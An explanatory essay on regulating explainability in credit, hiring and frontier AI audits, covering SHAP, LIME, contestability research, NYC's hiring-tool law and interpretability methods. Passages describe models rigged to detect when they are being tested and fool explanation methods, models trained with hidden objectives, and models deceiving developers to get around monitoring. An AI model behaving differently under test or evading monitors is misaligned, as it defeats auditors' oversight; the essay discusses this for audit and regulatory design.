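An approval is monotonic in a feature, such as savings, if raising that feature further never takes the score below the pass mark. An auditor can look for exceptions by submitting records that vary the applicant's age, income and savings. Finding none in a limited number of queries is good evidence that the condition holds, but not proof.

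This is the only test in which an unusual record may be the right one to submit. If a group member moves out of the district on the bank's advice, she will become the first person in town with that combination of features, and the model's output for that combination will decide her real application. Applicant (1,1,1) would not get the loan by moving alone, but she would get it if she also applied offline.

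### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues propose that providers attach a card to each explanation, stating what the recipient may conclude from it. Their loan example uses a decision tree trained on German credit data. The card advises a refused applicant to open a savings account and deposit 100 Deutschmarks. According to the card, any larger amount will also work, provided the applicant does not open a checking account. Housing and other loans make no difference, but a change in job or number of dependants might.

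SHAP needs a more technical card. In the second example, a doctor sees a chart of SHAP values for age from a model that predicts heart disease. For one patient and the 50 most similar ones, the values appear to rise with age, so the doctor would expect a higher predicted risk if that patient were older. But the model's prediction falls when only this patient's age increases, because the SHAP values of other features also depend on age.

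The card shows this by varying age for each of the similar patients and drawing a band around the resulting changes in the prediction. The doctor can read the chart as showing how the prediction changes with age if the band is narrow, but not if it is wide. Günther and colleagues prove that when each feature's SHAP values depend almost entirely on that feature, a sum of separate effects, one per feature, approximates the model in that region with a mean squared error of at most $d^2\varepsilon$. Here $d$ is the number of features, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest variance in any feature's SHAP values that the feature itself does not account for. With ten features and an $\varepsilon$ of 0.0001, the bound is 0.01, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.1. That is large if the output is a probability, so the guarantee is useful only when $\varepsilon$ is very small.

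They suggest that cards could help companies meet the transparency duties in Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act, but they have not yet tested whether cards prevent misunderstandings. The company also writes its own card, so a card for the rigged model could truthfully advise the applicant to move and apply offline, without mentioning that people outside her group get the loan without doing either. Still, an auditor can query the model to check the definite statements on a card, and an ordinary SHAP chart contains very few such statements.

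### What it takes to contest a decision

Many researchers have defended explanations as a way for people to challenge decisions. For example, a loan applicant who sees that a higher income counted against her would suspect a mistake. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, examine how far this argument goes. They call a decision wrong if it differs from the one the bank would reach by applying its own threshold to the true probability that an applicant with her features repays.

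Their theorem on LIME concerns an applicant who rightly believes that a feature such as income can only raise the chance of repayment, but LIME gives income a negative coefficient $w$. It assumes that LIME samples altered copies of her record only within a set distance of it, drawing each feature independently. If LIME's mean squared error is smaller than the variance of the product $w \times \text{income}$ across those copies, the model's estimate is wrong for at least one record within that distance.

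The proof assumes that the model is right about every nearby record, so its estimates never fall as income rises, apart from the effects of other features. A downward-sloping line fits such a model badly. The line's error is smallest when the model is flat in income, where it equals the variance. A smaller error therefore means that the model is wrong about at least one nearby record.

"Somewhere nearby" may not include the applicant's own decision. Freiesleben and colleagues give a counterexample with one feature, $x$, between 0 and 1. The true chance of repayment equals $x$, and the bank lends if its estimate is above 0.5. The bank's model estimates $2x$ when $x$ is below 0.5 and $2-2x$ otherwise. The first row below shows their case, and the second applies the same model to another applicant.

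| Applicant's $x$ | LIME's line | Model's estimate | Decision | True chance | Correct decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | $2-2x$ | 0.8 | Loan | 0.6 | Loan |
| 0.8 | $2-2x$ | 0.4 | Refusal | 0.8 | Loan |

LIME gives both applicants the same explanation, which contradicts common sense in both cases, but the bank's decision is wrong only for the second. The explanation therefore cannot show which applicant has a valid complaint. LIME's default software for tables provides even weaker evidence, because it also gives weight to copies that differ greatly from the applicant's record and so does not meet the theorem's conditions. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for counterfactual explanations and for anchors, which are sets of conditions that nearly always lead to the same decision. Both types of explanation can show that the model makes a wrong decision about somebody similar,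 but not that its decision about the applicant is wrong.

They also trained a decision tree on the German Credit data that produced an explanation of this kind. The tree refused an applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have accepted the same person for 1,382. Most people would find this absurd. The reversal is good evidence that the tree is unreliable, but the applicant may still have been a bad risk at either amount.

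Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that can justify reversing a decision.

- **Equally good models disagree.** Suppose a bank retrains its model 100 times, making its arbitrary choices at random, and 35 of the models would accept the applicant. Whichever decision is correct, a model from this process has about a 35% chance or more of getting her case wrong.
- **The bank used incorrect data.** If the bank recorded the wrong income and the model would have accepted the correct one, the bank cannot defend the refusal without questioning its own model. To find such errors, the applicant needs to see her recorded values and submit a limited number of alternatives to the model.
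- **The bank overlooked relevant evidence.** A student whom software accuses of cheating can produce earlier drafts or a version history. A lender's model may have no input for comparable evidence, so a person has to assess it.

Incorrect data is the easiest ground to audit. The auditor can take files in which the bank has admitted an error, rerun the model with the correct values, and check whether the bank reversed its decision wherever the output changed. Disagreement between models is easier to manipulate, because a bank that trains the models itself can select ones that agree. The auditor should therefore set the procedure and draw the sample.

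These three grounds concern mistakes in prediction, and Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately leave discrimination aside. In the bank's town, all sixteen models reject every group member, so an applicant who asked whether equally good models disagreed would learn that they did not. Her data would also be correct. To detect discrimination, she would need the tests for protected characteristics and proxies, which require data on other people.

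Freiesleben and colleagues argue that EU law may already give people a right to such evidence. Article 22 of the GDPR lets a person contest a decision based solely on automated processing and express their point of view, but gives little detail on how they can do so. Companies could object that training extra models and answering queries is expensive and might reveal trade secrets. Freiesleben and colleagues reply that the right to contest may mean little without this evidence, and that a company unable to provide it should perhaps not automate the decision. They leave open who should supply the evidence when the company's interests conflict with the applicant's.

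### Models that people can read

Many of these difficulties come from models that nobody can read. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that organisations making high-stakes decisions should use readable models, such as short scorecards or small decision trees, instead of trying to explain unreadable ones. An explanation that matched a complex model on every input would be a copy of it, so a simpler explanation must be wrong for some inputs. She also argued that readable models are often about as accurate as complex ones for data in tables with meaningful features.

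An auditor who reads a model can find discrimination that other tests miss. SHAP misrepresents the rigged model for the bank's town, and changing one feature at a time can miss the discrimination. But the whole model is one sentence long, and anyone who reads it can see that the model uses group membership and can ask why it has a separate rule for people who do not exist.

Readable models predicted about as well as complex ones in two sets of experiments on the German Credit data, although the usual objection to them is that they predict less well. Bordt and colleagues found that a logistic regression was right for 74% of people and a gradient-boosted model for 76%. Freiesleben and colleagues got 73% with a tree limited to three levels of questions and 68% with one of unlimited size. All of these models add little at best, since 70% of the people in the data set are good risks and always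 predicting "good" would score 70%. With only 1,000 records, the data set also cannot settle the question for a large lender, for which two percentage points would mean 20,000 more wrong predictions per million applications. Such a lender has to measure on its own data whether a complex model is accurate enough to justify using it.

Another objection is that a scorecard suits a loan application but not an X-ray, where a model works with thousands of pixels that mean nothing individually. Bordt and colleagues warn that excluding black-box models from all high-risk uses, including health care, could hold back innovation. They expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but in 2022 they knew of no research that had tested this in an adversarial setting. A scorecard with hundreds of related features may also be too complex for people to follow.

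A readable model can still discriminate by proxy. If a model refuses everyone from a particular district, an auditor can see that rule in the model but needs data about the residents to discover whether the district is a proxy for a protected characteristic. Such proxies are easier to find in simple models. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson, 2018) shows that, when a model is a weighted sum of features, a standard optimisation method can efficiently find combinations of features that are associated with a protected characteristic and also influence the output. The method can also allow for an input that the organisation has a legitimate business need to use.

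## Whether to name a method, a property or both

A legislature that knows which properties it wants lenders to demonstrate still has to decide how much flexibility to give them in demonstrating those properties. It can name a method such as SHAP, name only the property, or name the property and accept a method as part of the evidence. Creditors and consumer groups argued about the same kind of flexibility in 1982, over US guidance on reasons for refusing credit. Writers on regulation call rules that name a method "design standards" and rules that name a property "performance standards". The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University, notes that few rules are purely one or the other.

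### The case for naming a method

The AI Act requires a bank's system to be "sufficiently" transparent, but the bank cannot tell from that word when it has done enough. *How Should AI Decisions Be Explained?* (Fresz, Dubovitskaya and colleagues, 2024) lists 17 properties that a law might require of an explanation or of the process behind it, such as correctness, compactness and consistency. It reports that researchers do not agree on how to measure the first twelve, and that different measures can contradict each other. Two competent auditors could therefore read the same file and disagree about whether the bank complies. If the law names the method, the software version and the baseline, the bank can determine whether it complies before it uses the model.

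Chung, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *False Sense of Security in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, suggest that precise but possibly misaligned guidance in the AI Act might have been more useful than its silence on explainability, because companies around the world now have to guess what it will require. They praise the US duty to give specific reasons for refusing credit as clear and practicable. That example supports them only in part, because the duty requires a property of the explanation rather than a particular method, and they attribute its success to its narrow scope.

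Naming a method also makes filings comparable. If fifty banks explain their refusals with the same program and the same kind of baseline, a regulator can compare the results and ask why one bank's model relies more heavily on postcode than the others. If one bank files SHAP values, another counterfactuals and a third a rule list, the regulator cannot tell whether the differences come from the models or the methods.

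Naming a method also makes enforcement cheaper. An inspector with a checklist can see whether a bank has filed its Shapley values, and failing to file them is a breach whether or not the model discriminates. To prove discrimination, the inspector would need data on protected characteristics, access to the model and probably an expert witness. A small regulator may be able to afford only cases about missing filings.

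Fixing the method gives a bank less room to choose a flattering explanation, which is the argument for naming a method that is most relevant to manipulation. A bank that can choose its methods, seeds and baselines does not need to rig anything, as Bordt and colleagues showed by producing four different charts for one person. Most banks would probably never build a deceptive model, but many might rerun the software if the first chart looked awkward. A rule that fixed the whole procedure in advance would prevent that.

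### A study that ranks SHAP first

A legislature convinced by these arguments would need to choose a method, and recent research appears to offer one. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026), in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*, scored ten often-cited methods. Each method got between one and five points on seven properties, such as whether it lists only features that influence the output. A legal expert on the team then decided which properties each provision of the Act requires, and the final score averages the results by category. SHAP came first for all three sets of provisions they examined. The table shows four of the methods for Article 86, the right to an explanation of a decision. LIME did not make the top three, so its row comes from applying their formula to its published points.

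| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| LIME | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

The points are expert opinions, not measurements. ChatGPT produced the first estimates, and the researchers revised every one after consulting the literature. They warn that the scores are relative to the ten methods and do not prove legal compliance. The ranking held when they changed the legal weights by up to 0.2, but this check did not test the points.

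Some of SHAP's scores look too high. Its top marks for faithfulness apply to exact Shapley values, and Sovrano and colleagues acknowledge that approximations such as Kernel SHAP can be less faithful. A bank that can only query a model it bought would usually have to use an approximation. SHAP also gets four out of five for stability, although Hwang and colleagues found that two runs on the same refusal could give entirely different main reasons.

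Robustness includes a score for "adversarial robustness", on which SHAP gets four points and LIME one. The paper defines this as resistance to adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to mislead a system, such as the photograph of a dog with the heat map of a cat. The score therefore does not cover a bank that rigs its model or picks a convenient baseline, because neither changes the applicant's input. The paper does not discuss rigged models or cite the 2020 experiment in which they fooled SHAP.

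Correcting this would hardly change the result for Article 86, because of how the formula works. The team judged that the article only partly requires adversarial robustness, so it counts half as much as stability. With both scores divided by five, SHAP's robustness is

$$\frac{0.8 + 0.5 \times 0.8}{1.5} = 0.80.$$

If SHAP got one point instead of four for adversarial robustness, the 0.8 in the second term would become 0.2 and its robustness score would fall to 0.60. Its overall score would be 0.73, still the highest. Under Articles 13 and 14, where this property has full weight, SHAP would drop from 0.84 to 0.69 and fall just behind RuleSHAP, which is built on SHAP.

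A method can score well on average despite a weakness in one area. Relying on the average is reasonable for a developer choosing a tool to find her own mistakes. But a bank that wants to deceive a regulator needs only one weakness, so a legislature should not treat a high average as a reason to require SHAP.

### The case against

If a law names one attribution method, the owner of a model knows exactly what to prepare for. The 2020 experiment suggested that an examiner can catch some owners by using a method they did not expect. The examiner loses that advantage unless the law also allows other methods.

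Attribution methods also change faster than laws, which take years to amend. The EU could not have listed RuleSHAP in the AI Act, adopted in 2024, because the method dates from 2025, yet it already comes second in two of the three rankings by Sovrano and colleagues. The field has not settled on a standard set of methods. The 30 surveys reviewed by Sovrano's team cover more than 100 methods, about 82% of which appear in fewer than five surveys, and Chung and colleagues conclude that no method is clearly better than the rest. A method named in an official text can stay there for decades, as the two comparisons in the US credit commentary have, although they suit scorecards much better than models with interacting features.

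The third objection is that companies may treat the filing as the goal. If filing Shapley values is enough to comply, a bank has no legal reason under that rule to care what the values show. Bordt and colleagues cite a warning by the legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale that a right to an explanation could nurture a "transparency fallacy", in which a box-ticking exercise gives a misleading appearance of compliance. Chung and colleagues fear the same outcome from vague duties, so the risk is not unique to rules that name a method, but those rules give companies a specific task they can complete as a formality.

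Bordt and colleagues considered what their experiments meant for the draft AI Act, which required that users be able to interpret a system's output. They saw two ways to read this requirement. If it was a strict duty to explain, they argued, companies could not use black-box models for high-risk purposes at all, because such models could only be explained post hoc and post-hoc explanations were unsuitable. If explanation was only one route to transparency, lawmakers should state what the transparency was for and choose means that served that purpose, such as direct tests for discrimination. Under either reading, they called for more specific provisions. They therefore want legal certainty as much as the defenders of named methods do, but about the objective. The final Act kept nearly the same wording in Article 13, so it is still unclear which reading applies.

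### How property-based rules fail

Property-based rules, or performance standards, have a long but mixed record in other fields. US presidents of both parties have favoured them for their flexibility. But the law professor Cary Coglianese argues in The Regulatory Review's *What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* that such a rule "can only be as good as a regulator's ability to monitor outcomes". He considers the superiority of these standards largely theoretical, because few researchers have studied how they work in practice.

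*On the Pitfalls of Performance Standards*, in The Regulatory Review, gives examples of firms that cheated on standards and others that complied with them. American car makers designed air bags to pass a crash test that used dummies the size of an average man, and the air bags killed children and smaller adults in otherwise minor accidents. Makers of medicine bottles met a child-resistance standard with caps that adults also struggled to open. Many adults then left the bottles open, which put children at greater risk of poisoning.

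Tests for AI models can fail in the same way. Even when a rule names a property, a regulator may check it only by testing whether changing an applicant's recorded sex changes the decision. A developer can then train a discriminatory model to pass that fixed test, as the example with a second perfect proxy showed.

Property-based rules can also be too vague. Fresz and colleagues find that different areas of EU law require different things from an explanation. A company director who relies on a model's recommendation wants to check that it is plausible, while an applicant wants grounds to question it. A law that only requires decisions to be "explainable" serves neither of them well. Property-based rules are also expensive to enforce. Bordt and colleagues prefer external testing to explanations, but they concede that an examiner would need considerable staff and money, and that checking a system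 built by a large team could be impossible even with the code and training data.

### Volkswagen's emissions software

The best-known case of a product that detected its own test involved Volkswagen's diesel cars. US law limited how much pollution a car could emit, and the authorities checked compliance in a laboratory. Some of Volkswagen's diesel engines could not meet the limits without losing performance, according to Resources' *Measuring Fuel Economy and Emissions*. The company installed software that detected the laboratory equipment and kept emissions low only during the test. Slack and colleagues' rigged models also detect when they are being tested and change their behaviour during the test.

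Volkswagen evaded the US standard for nitrogen oxides for seven years before a small non-profit paid a university researcher to test two of its cars on the road. The cars emitted up to 40 times as much pollution as everyone had assumed from the legal limits. Volkswagen's chief executive resigned, and the company faced a judgment of $14.7 billion, according to Coglianese and Nash in *The Challenges of Performance-Based Regulation*.

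Regulators had seen something similar in the 1990s. Makers of heavy diesel truck engines had to pass a laboratory test that averaged emissions over more than a dozen combinations of speed and torque. The engines passed, but on the road their onboard computers allegedly changed the fuel mix to make them more responsive. The makers denied using illegal devices and settled for $83 million. Twenty years later, regulators still relied on a laboratory test that a car's software could detect.

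A predictable test can undermine a performance standard as well as a rule that names a method. Opponents of method-naming rules can cite Volkswagen as proof that firms will prepare for a known test, but the emissions limit in that case was a performance standard. Car makers were free to meet it however they liked, and its weakness was that the test was predictable.

The comparison with AI models also fails at the road test. The law limits emissions, which are a physical quantity, so one good measurement on the road was enough to establish whether a car complied. An explanation can't be independently measured in this way, because nobody can observe a decision's true attributions. The closest equivalent for a bank would be to examine its decisions about real applicants. In the bank's town, this would immediately show that the model refuses every member of the protected group, but not whether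 it uses group membership or the district.

Another difference is that anyone can buy a car and drive it with measuring equipment in the boot, but nobody can buy a bank's model. US law also expressly prohibited "defeat devices", so Volkswagen's software was illegal in itself. A legislature could copy that ban by prohibiting any component that makes a model behave differently when an examiner is testing it.

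### New York City's law on hiring tools

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) is a better test of what happens when a law specifies a calculation. It covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring and promotion. Employers that use such software must have an independent auditor check it for bias every year, publish a summary and notify candidates. The rules took effect on 5 July 2023, according to *Roundtable with Audit Industry Stakeholders* (2023), from the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection.

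The law specifies a measure of outcomes, the impact ratio, and does not require SHAP or any other explanation. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by that of the group with the highest rate. If a tool advances 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5 = 0.8. For tools that score candidates, the auditor uses the share of each group that scores above the median instead of its selection rate. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer with a ratio of 0.3 can comply by publishing that number, although other discrimination laws still apply.

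*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 155 students searched for evidence of compliance by 391 employers and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. These results are hard to interpret because employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their software. A missing report may mean that an employer broke the law, uses no such software, or decided that the law did not cover it.

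Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every published audit they could find, 116 in total, for *Auditing the Audits*. The audits used a simple ratio, each group's selection rate divided by that of the most selected group, but their results were not comparable. No ratio should exceed 1, yet 54% of the audits contained at least one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups to include. In 53% of the audits, at least one ratio was below 0.8, the threshold below which the four-fifths rule suggests a problem.

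Employers and auditors had even more freedom in choosing the data. An employer may rely on figures pooled from several employers, possibly including none of its own, and auditors may use artificial test data if real data are too scarce. Some audits used scores from a random number generator. About half of any large group will then score above the median, so the ratios will be close to 1 whatever the real tool does.

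Pooling can also cancel out bias in opposite directions. In this invented example, one tool screens candidates for two jobs.

| Job | Men selected | Women selected | Lowest impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Office | 25 of 100 | 50 of 100 | 0.5 |
| Pooled | 75 of 200 | 75 of 200 | 1.0 |

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) criticises the city's guidance for ignoring this distinction between pooled figures and figures for each position.

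The median can also hide bias. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median, which gives a ratio of 1. The employer interviews only the 20 candidates with the highest scores, and 16 of them are men. The ratio of women's interview rate to men's is 0.04/0.16 = 0.25, but the law does not require the auditor to calculate it.

Missing data make the published ratios less certain. In 83% of the audits, the sex or race of some applicants was unknown. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. If $s$ of a group's $a$ known applicants were selected and $x$ applicants have no recorded group, the group's true selection rate lies between

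$$\frac{s}{a+x} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{s+x}{a+x}.$$

In the example with 40 of 100 women selected, 50 unknown applicants would put the women's rate between 0.27 and 0.60. Its ratio to the men's rate of 0.5 could then be from 0.53 to 1.2. Across the audits that gave the necessary figures, 70% of the ratios could be below 0.8 in the worst case. This assumes that all the unknown applicants belong to one group, which is unlikely. If they resemble the known applicants, the share falls to 28%.

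An audit of Barcelona's public employment agency shows what a single overall figure can miss. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) found that women made up 51.5% of registered job seekers and 49.8% of those hired, and argues that an audit of the New York type would have cleared the system. Between registration and hiring, however, the audit found gender ratios in shortlisting of 0.786 for mid-salary jobs and 0.758 for full-time jobs. A New York auditor might also have measured shortlisting, if the software did it, but could have pooled all the jobs into one figure.

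### The State Comptroller's audit

Enforcement can fail even when a law prescribes a fixed calculation, which is supposed to be easy to enforce. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that a December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller called the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in its first two years "ineffective". The Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline about hiring tools, and 75% of the calls never reached the department responsible. The department had found one problem in 32 published audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32.

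This result partly supports naming a method. Outsiders found the potential problems by comparing published documents with a fixed list of requirements, and would have found it much harder to judge whether 32 hiring tools were "fair". But a rule that is easy to enforce can still be poorly enforced. The department had the same list but did not use its own workbook for such reviews or consult the city's technology office.

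Enforcement may now improve. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations, including interviews and demonstrations of the tools where appropriate. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department also has more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority. Employers risk penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day.

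Better enforcement would produce more audits with fewer errors, but a fully compliant employer could still publish pooled figures that hide bias in a particular job. The city specified the formula but let employers and auditors choose much of the data, and it did not say what result a tool had to achieve.

### Three model clauses

The following clauses are illustrations for comparison and are not ready to enact. They assume that other provisions define the terms and set the penalties.

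> **Illustration A: method only.** A lender that refuses credit on the basis of a model's output shall calculate Shapley values for that output and file them with the regulator.

> **Illustration B: property only.** A lender shall not use a model that relies on a protected characteristic or a proxy for one. It shall give each refused applicant the reasons that led to the refusal. It shall prove compliance with both duties on request.

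> **Illustration C: property and method.**
> (1) The duties in Illustration B apply.
> (2) As part of its proof, the lender shall file Shapley values calculated with the software version, settings and baseline group in the Schedule. It may add evidence from any other method. The Shapley values alone do not prove compliance.
> (3) The auditor shall draw all samples from the lender's full records. The auditor may inspect the model's code and parameters and may use other methods without notice.
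> (4) The regulator shall test the method in the Schedule against models built to make it produce misleading results, and shall publish the results of these tests.
> (5) The Schedule expires after two years unless the regulator renews it in light of these tests.

The table shows how each clause deals with three lenders. The first has rigged its model, the second has not rigged its model but picks a convenient baseline, and the third is honest but careless.

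| Lender | A: method only | B: property only | C: both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rigged model | Complies | In breach, but the auditor may lack the access to show it | In breach, and the auditor can inspect the model |
| Chosen baseline | Complies | May offer the chart as proof | Cannot choose the baseline |
| Careless but honest | Complies by filing a chart that nobody reads | May be in breach without knowing it | Knows what to file, but pays the most |

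In the bank's town, filing the rigged model's misleading Shapley values satisfies Illustration A. Filing the openly discriminatory model's values, which attribute its output entirely to group membership, also satisfies it, because the clause requires only the calculation. A regulator could use the second filing as evidence under a separate discrimination law, but only against a lender that had not rigged its model.

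Under Illustration B, an auditor who can query the model can expose the violation by changing the applicant's group and district together. She need not know which one the model uses, because the clause prohibits relying on either. Features in real data match protected characteristics less closely, and a lender could argue for months about how close the match must be before a feature counts as a proxy. The clause also gives the auditor no right to query the model, although a lender that refused access would find it hard to prove compliance.

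Under Illustration C, she has access to the code, where she could find a component that recognises altered records. If the lender had instead trained a neural network to behave this way, she would not see it in the code. But she could at least learn from the regulator's tests under paragraph 4 how easily such a network can make the prescribed version of SHAP give misleading explanations.

In an earlier example, switching the baseline from men on low incomes to men on high incomes halved the points that SHAP attributed to sex. Under Illustration A, a lender can make that switch. Under Illustration B, it can offer the resulting chart as part of its proof, and the auditor has to either recognise the problem or ignore the chart and test the model herself.

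Under Illustration C, the Schedule might prescribe a random sample of everyone the lender approved in the past year, and the auditor would draw it, so the lender would no longer control the comparison. But none of the three clauses prevents the lender from training many models and keeping an accurate one with a convenient chart. The lender would gain less from this under Illustration C, because the chart does not prove compliance.

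Suppose a careless but honest small lender buys a model from a supplier. The model uses postcodes, which reveal ethnic origin in that area, but nobody at the lender has thought about this. Under Illustration A, an employee runs the SHAP package on its default settings, which show only ten features, and files the resulting chart. The chart may leave out the postcode. If the postcode does appear, an attentive employee might notice the problem, but the clause does not require anyone to examine the chart.

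Illustration B puts this lender in the worst position. The lender's managers believe they comply because ethnic origin is not an input, and they may learn otherwise only when an applicant sues. If they ask a consultant what proof they need, the consultant may well suggest a SHAP chart, since that is what other firms file. The property-based rule would then lead to the same paperwork as Illustration A, with the consultant choosing the settings.

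Illustration C tells the lender what to file and gives it an auditor who would look for proxies, but it is the most expensive of the three. The lender may also be unable to give the auditor the code unless its supplier contract allows it. A simple scorecard would reduce the cost, because calculating its Shapley values with a fixed baseline takes only subtraction and the auditor can read the whole model. A regulator could also audit small lenders less often.

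The Schedule in Illustration C is itself a published test that a lender can prepare for. The auditor's right to use other methods without notice makes such preparation riskier, though a well-funded lender could try to prepare for several methods at once. The expiry date guards against a busy regulator never getting round to its review. If that happens, the prescribed method lapses but the duties in paragraph 1 stay in force, so lenders still have to prove that their models do not discriminate.

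## Interpretability in audits of frontier AI models

An auditor of a bank's model asks whether an input such as sex or postcode affected a decision. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, and most are large language models, which take in and produce text. Their auditors instead want to know whether training has given a model a hidden objective, whether it performs worse in tests than it could, and whether it can do something dangerous, such as help make a biological weapon.

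A ranking of inputs does little to answer these questions. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden problems, and some of the models subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions. If a user asked one of those models about a gas pipeline, a SHAP chart might show that the word "pipeline" had a large effect on the answer, but it would probably show the same for an impartial model.

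Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model. As a language model processes a text, each of its layers computes long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers try to work out what these represent. They need white-box access to the model to do this.

### Probes, sparse autoencoders and attribution graphs

A probe is a small classifier that reads one piece of information from a model's activations. To build a probe for false statements, a researcher collects statements that the model should recognise as true or false and records its activations for each. She then fits weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

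$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}}$$

is close to 1 for the false statements and close to 0 for the true ones. Here $a$ is the list of activations and $p$ is the probe's estimate of the probability that the statement is false.

A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may not use it. Suppose a layer has two activations and only the first affects the output. If the second equals 1 when the user writes in French and 0 otherwise, a probe can detect French perfectly from an activation the model doesn't use. The distinction is the same as the one between proxy capacity and proxy use in credit models. To test for use, the researcher has to change the activation and see whether the output changes.

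A sparse autoencoder looks for many pieces of information at once, and nobody has to name them in advance. It is a second neural network that approximates each list of activations as a sum of a few patterns from a large dictionary:

$$a \approx \hat a = b + \sum_i f_i\, d_i.$$

Each $d_i$ is a pattern and $f_i$ is its strength, which is zero for nearly all patterns on any given text. Training chooses the dictionary that minimises

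$$\lVert a - \hat a \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i,$$

where the first term penalises inaccuracy, the second penalises the use of many patterns, and $\lambda$ sets the balance. Researchers call the patterns "features", although they are not inputs like income or age. A person or another AI model then has to label each pattern, usually by reading the texts on which it is strongest.

An attribution graph traces one output back through the model. It shows which words in the prompt activated which internal patterns, and how much each pattern contributed to later ones and to the answer. If a user asks for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the graph might show "Dallas" activating a pattern for Texas, which combines with a pattern for capitals to produce "Austin". Researchers usually build the graph from a simpler replacement for parts of the model, so the graph can be wrong wherever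 the replacement behaves differently from the original. The substitute models that companies can offer in place of a credit model have the same problem.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to evaluate them for systemic risks, such as large-scale cyberattacks or loss of human control. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way to comply. Working groups under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake drafted its safety chapter. According to the European Commission, the chapter concerns only a small number of providers, and they may demonstrate compliance in other ways (*Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)). Following the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance, so it offers less protection than a safe harbour.

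The Code requires "at least state-of-the-art" evaluations that suit the model and the risk, but it lets the provider choose the method. Its examples include benchmarks, simulations, red-teaming (in which testers try to provoke harmful behaviour) and "model organisms" (usually models that researchers have trained to have a problem). None of the Code's examples is an interpretability technique.

The Code requires the provider to give its evaluation teams adequate access to the model, including activations and gradients "as appropriate". An evaluator who wants to train a probe can therefore cite the Code, but the provider can reply that red-teaming is enough for the risk in question. The teams should also get the version of the model with the fewest safety restrictions, and enough time to evaluate it. The Code treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

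Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similar to one the provider has already found safe, or the provider searched early for qualified evaluators and failed to appoint any. In the second case, the provider must account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The Code sets stricter requirements for the quality of evaluations than for the choice of technique. Results must be as accurate as scientifically possible in the test setting, give some evidence of behaviour outside it, and be reproducible. The Code suggests ways to show this, such as using large samples and repeating runs under different conditions. A provider that trained several sparse autoencoders and reported only the most reassuring results would struggle to meet this standard.

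### California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

California's SB 53 became law on 29 September 2025, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy of the Act. New York's governor signed the final amendments to the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and the Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Both laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties apply to developers with annual revenues above $500 million.

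The two laws have nearly the same wording on outside evaluators. A large developer must publish a framework that describes its approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments and "the extent to which third-party evaluators were involved". A developer that involved none could apparently comply by saying so. The amended RAISE Act (New York State Senate bill S. 8828) is slightly stricter because the framework must describe this approach "in detail".

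The transparency provisions of both laws name no evaluation technique, and they mention a model's weights only as something to protect. A developer may publish the required information in a system card, the long document that often accompanies a new model. That information need not include interpretability results.

According to a California State Assembly analysis, a 2025 draft of SB 53 would have required annual third-party audits starting in 2030, to give the young auditing industry time to grow. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that the final New York law also dropped the third-party audits included in earlier drafts.

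A specific technique could still enter the law indirectly, because developers must describe how their framework incorporates national and international standards and industry best practice. If a standards body listed sparse autoencoders as good practice, developers would have to explain how they took that into account. SHAP became the expected method in banking in much the same way.

Both laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable. This prohibition may matter more for interpretability than any of the laws' provisions on evaluators. If a developer announced that sparse autoencoders show its model has no hidden objective, although its own tests found that the method misses most hidden objectives, the statement could well be misleading. In New York, the penalty is up to $1 million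 for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

Another provision requires developers to report a model that deceives them to get around their monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. California allows 15 days and New York 72 hours. This could discourage developers from running deception probes on everyday use, because doing so makes them more likely to discover something they have to report.

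### New audit laws and proposals

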